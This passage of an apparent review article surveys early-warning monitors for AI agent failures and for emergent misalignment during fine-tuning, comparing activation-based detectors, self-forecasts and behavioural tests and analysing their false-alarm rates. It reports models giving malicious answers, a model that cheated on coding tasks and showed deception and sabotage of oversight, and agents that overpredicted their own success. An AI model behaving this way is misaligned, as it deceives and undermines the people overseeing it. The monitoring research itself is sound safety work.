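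In one example, an agent trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone failed at step 20, and the first alarm came at step 13. By then the agent might already have made the mistake that caused the failure, such as repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode. Huang and colleagues labelled each run only as a success or a failure, so we know the alarm came seven steps before the run ended, but not whether it came before the failure started. Such an alarm can still save time and money, but it may not prevent the damage if the agent has already taken a harmful action. The study also doesn't cover unfamiliar tasks or agents, where the threshold might fail as Gao's did.

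Asking an agent whether it will succeed takes fewer resources than monitoring its internals, but it gives little warning. *BAGEN* (2026) asked agents to forecast whether they could finish a task within a fixed budget. In runs that eventually failed, the agents still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

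### Warnings during fine-tuning

A model can also develop a failure during training. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, leads it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. An early warning here would be an internal change that appears before the first malicious answers in a behavioural test.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to identify a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that is strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 examples each, varying the share of bad examples. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.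 Misaligned answers appeared at 25% for models trained on health advice and at 75% for models trained on code.

The feature therefore rose at a lower percentage of bad data than the misaligned behaviour did. But each percentage was tested on a separate, fully trained model, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature rises first during a single training run. A model trained on 5% bad data never failed the test, so an alarm about that model would be a false alarm if the aim was to predict its score. The alarm would be more useful as a warning about the data, since adding more of the same examples would eventually produce misaligned answers.

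Wang and colleagues found the feature by comparing misaligned models with the original, so they too already knew what kind of failure to look for. They leave identifying problems before they appear in behaviour to future research. One result suggests that the feature could reveal more than the failure it was chosen for. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

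In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues followed individual training runs. They identified directions in the model's activations for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the average activations had moved along each direction. A separate model used these seven numbers to estimate the share of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the estimate was above 6%.

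The monitor was calibrated on four fine-tuning datasets and tested on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where the measured share of misaligned answers passed 6%. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

Nearly all of those 20 alarms probably came at the crossing, not before it. An alarm before the crossing counts as a false positive, because the checkpoint is still classed as safe. A 2.0% false positive rate on 251 safe checkpoints is about 5 false alarms, so if these figures describe the same monitor, no more than about 5 of the 20 alarms could have come early. This follows from the design, since the monitor estimates how misaligned the model is now, not how misaligned it will become.

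The monitor may still be a useful substitute for behavioural tests because it doesn't require generating and grading answers at every checkpoint. But harmless fine-tuning can also shift the activations a lot, and Nghiem and colleagues note that the monitor may need to be recalibrated when the model or training method changes.

Other internal signals have been less consistent. Earlier research had linked emergent misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes during fine-tuning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this turn while training one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The turn appeared only in the first phase, and they conclude that such signals don't consistently track misaligned behaviour. The behaviour also depended on superficial features of the data. The model seemed to resist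 becoming misaligned a second time, but this resistance disappeared when the safe answers were about as long as the risky ones.

Frequent behavioural tests may make an early warning unnecessary during fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every 5 steps in 40-step fine-tuning runs. At the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, the models had on average already learned 93% of the intended task. A developer who keeps the checkpoints can go back to that one, so noticing the problem one checkpoint late wastes only a few steps of training. Someone reading a response as the model writes it can't go back in this way.

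Warnings are more useful in long, expensive training runs, but false alarms are also more wasteful there. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested monitors that try to predict which training runs will fail, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best monitor used statistics of the training curves and caught 41% of the failures. Stopping a run at each alarm would have saved an average of 20% of the compute budget per failing run, but lost 17% per healthy run. At those rates, stopping at every alarm saves compute overall only if more than about 46% of runs would otherwise fail.
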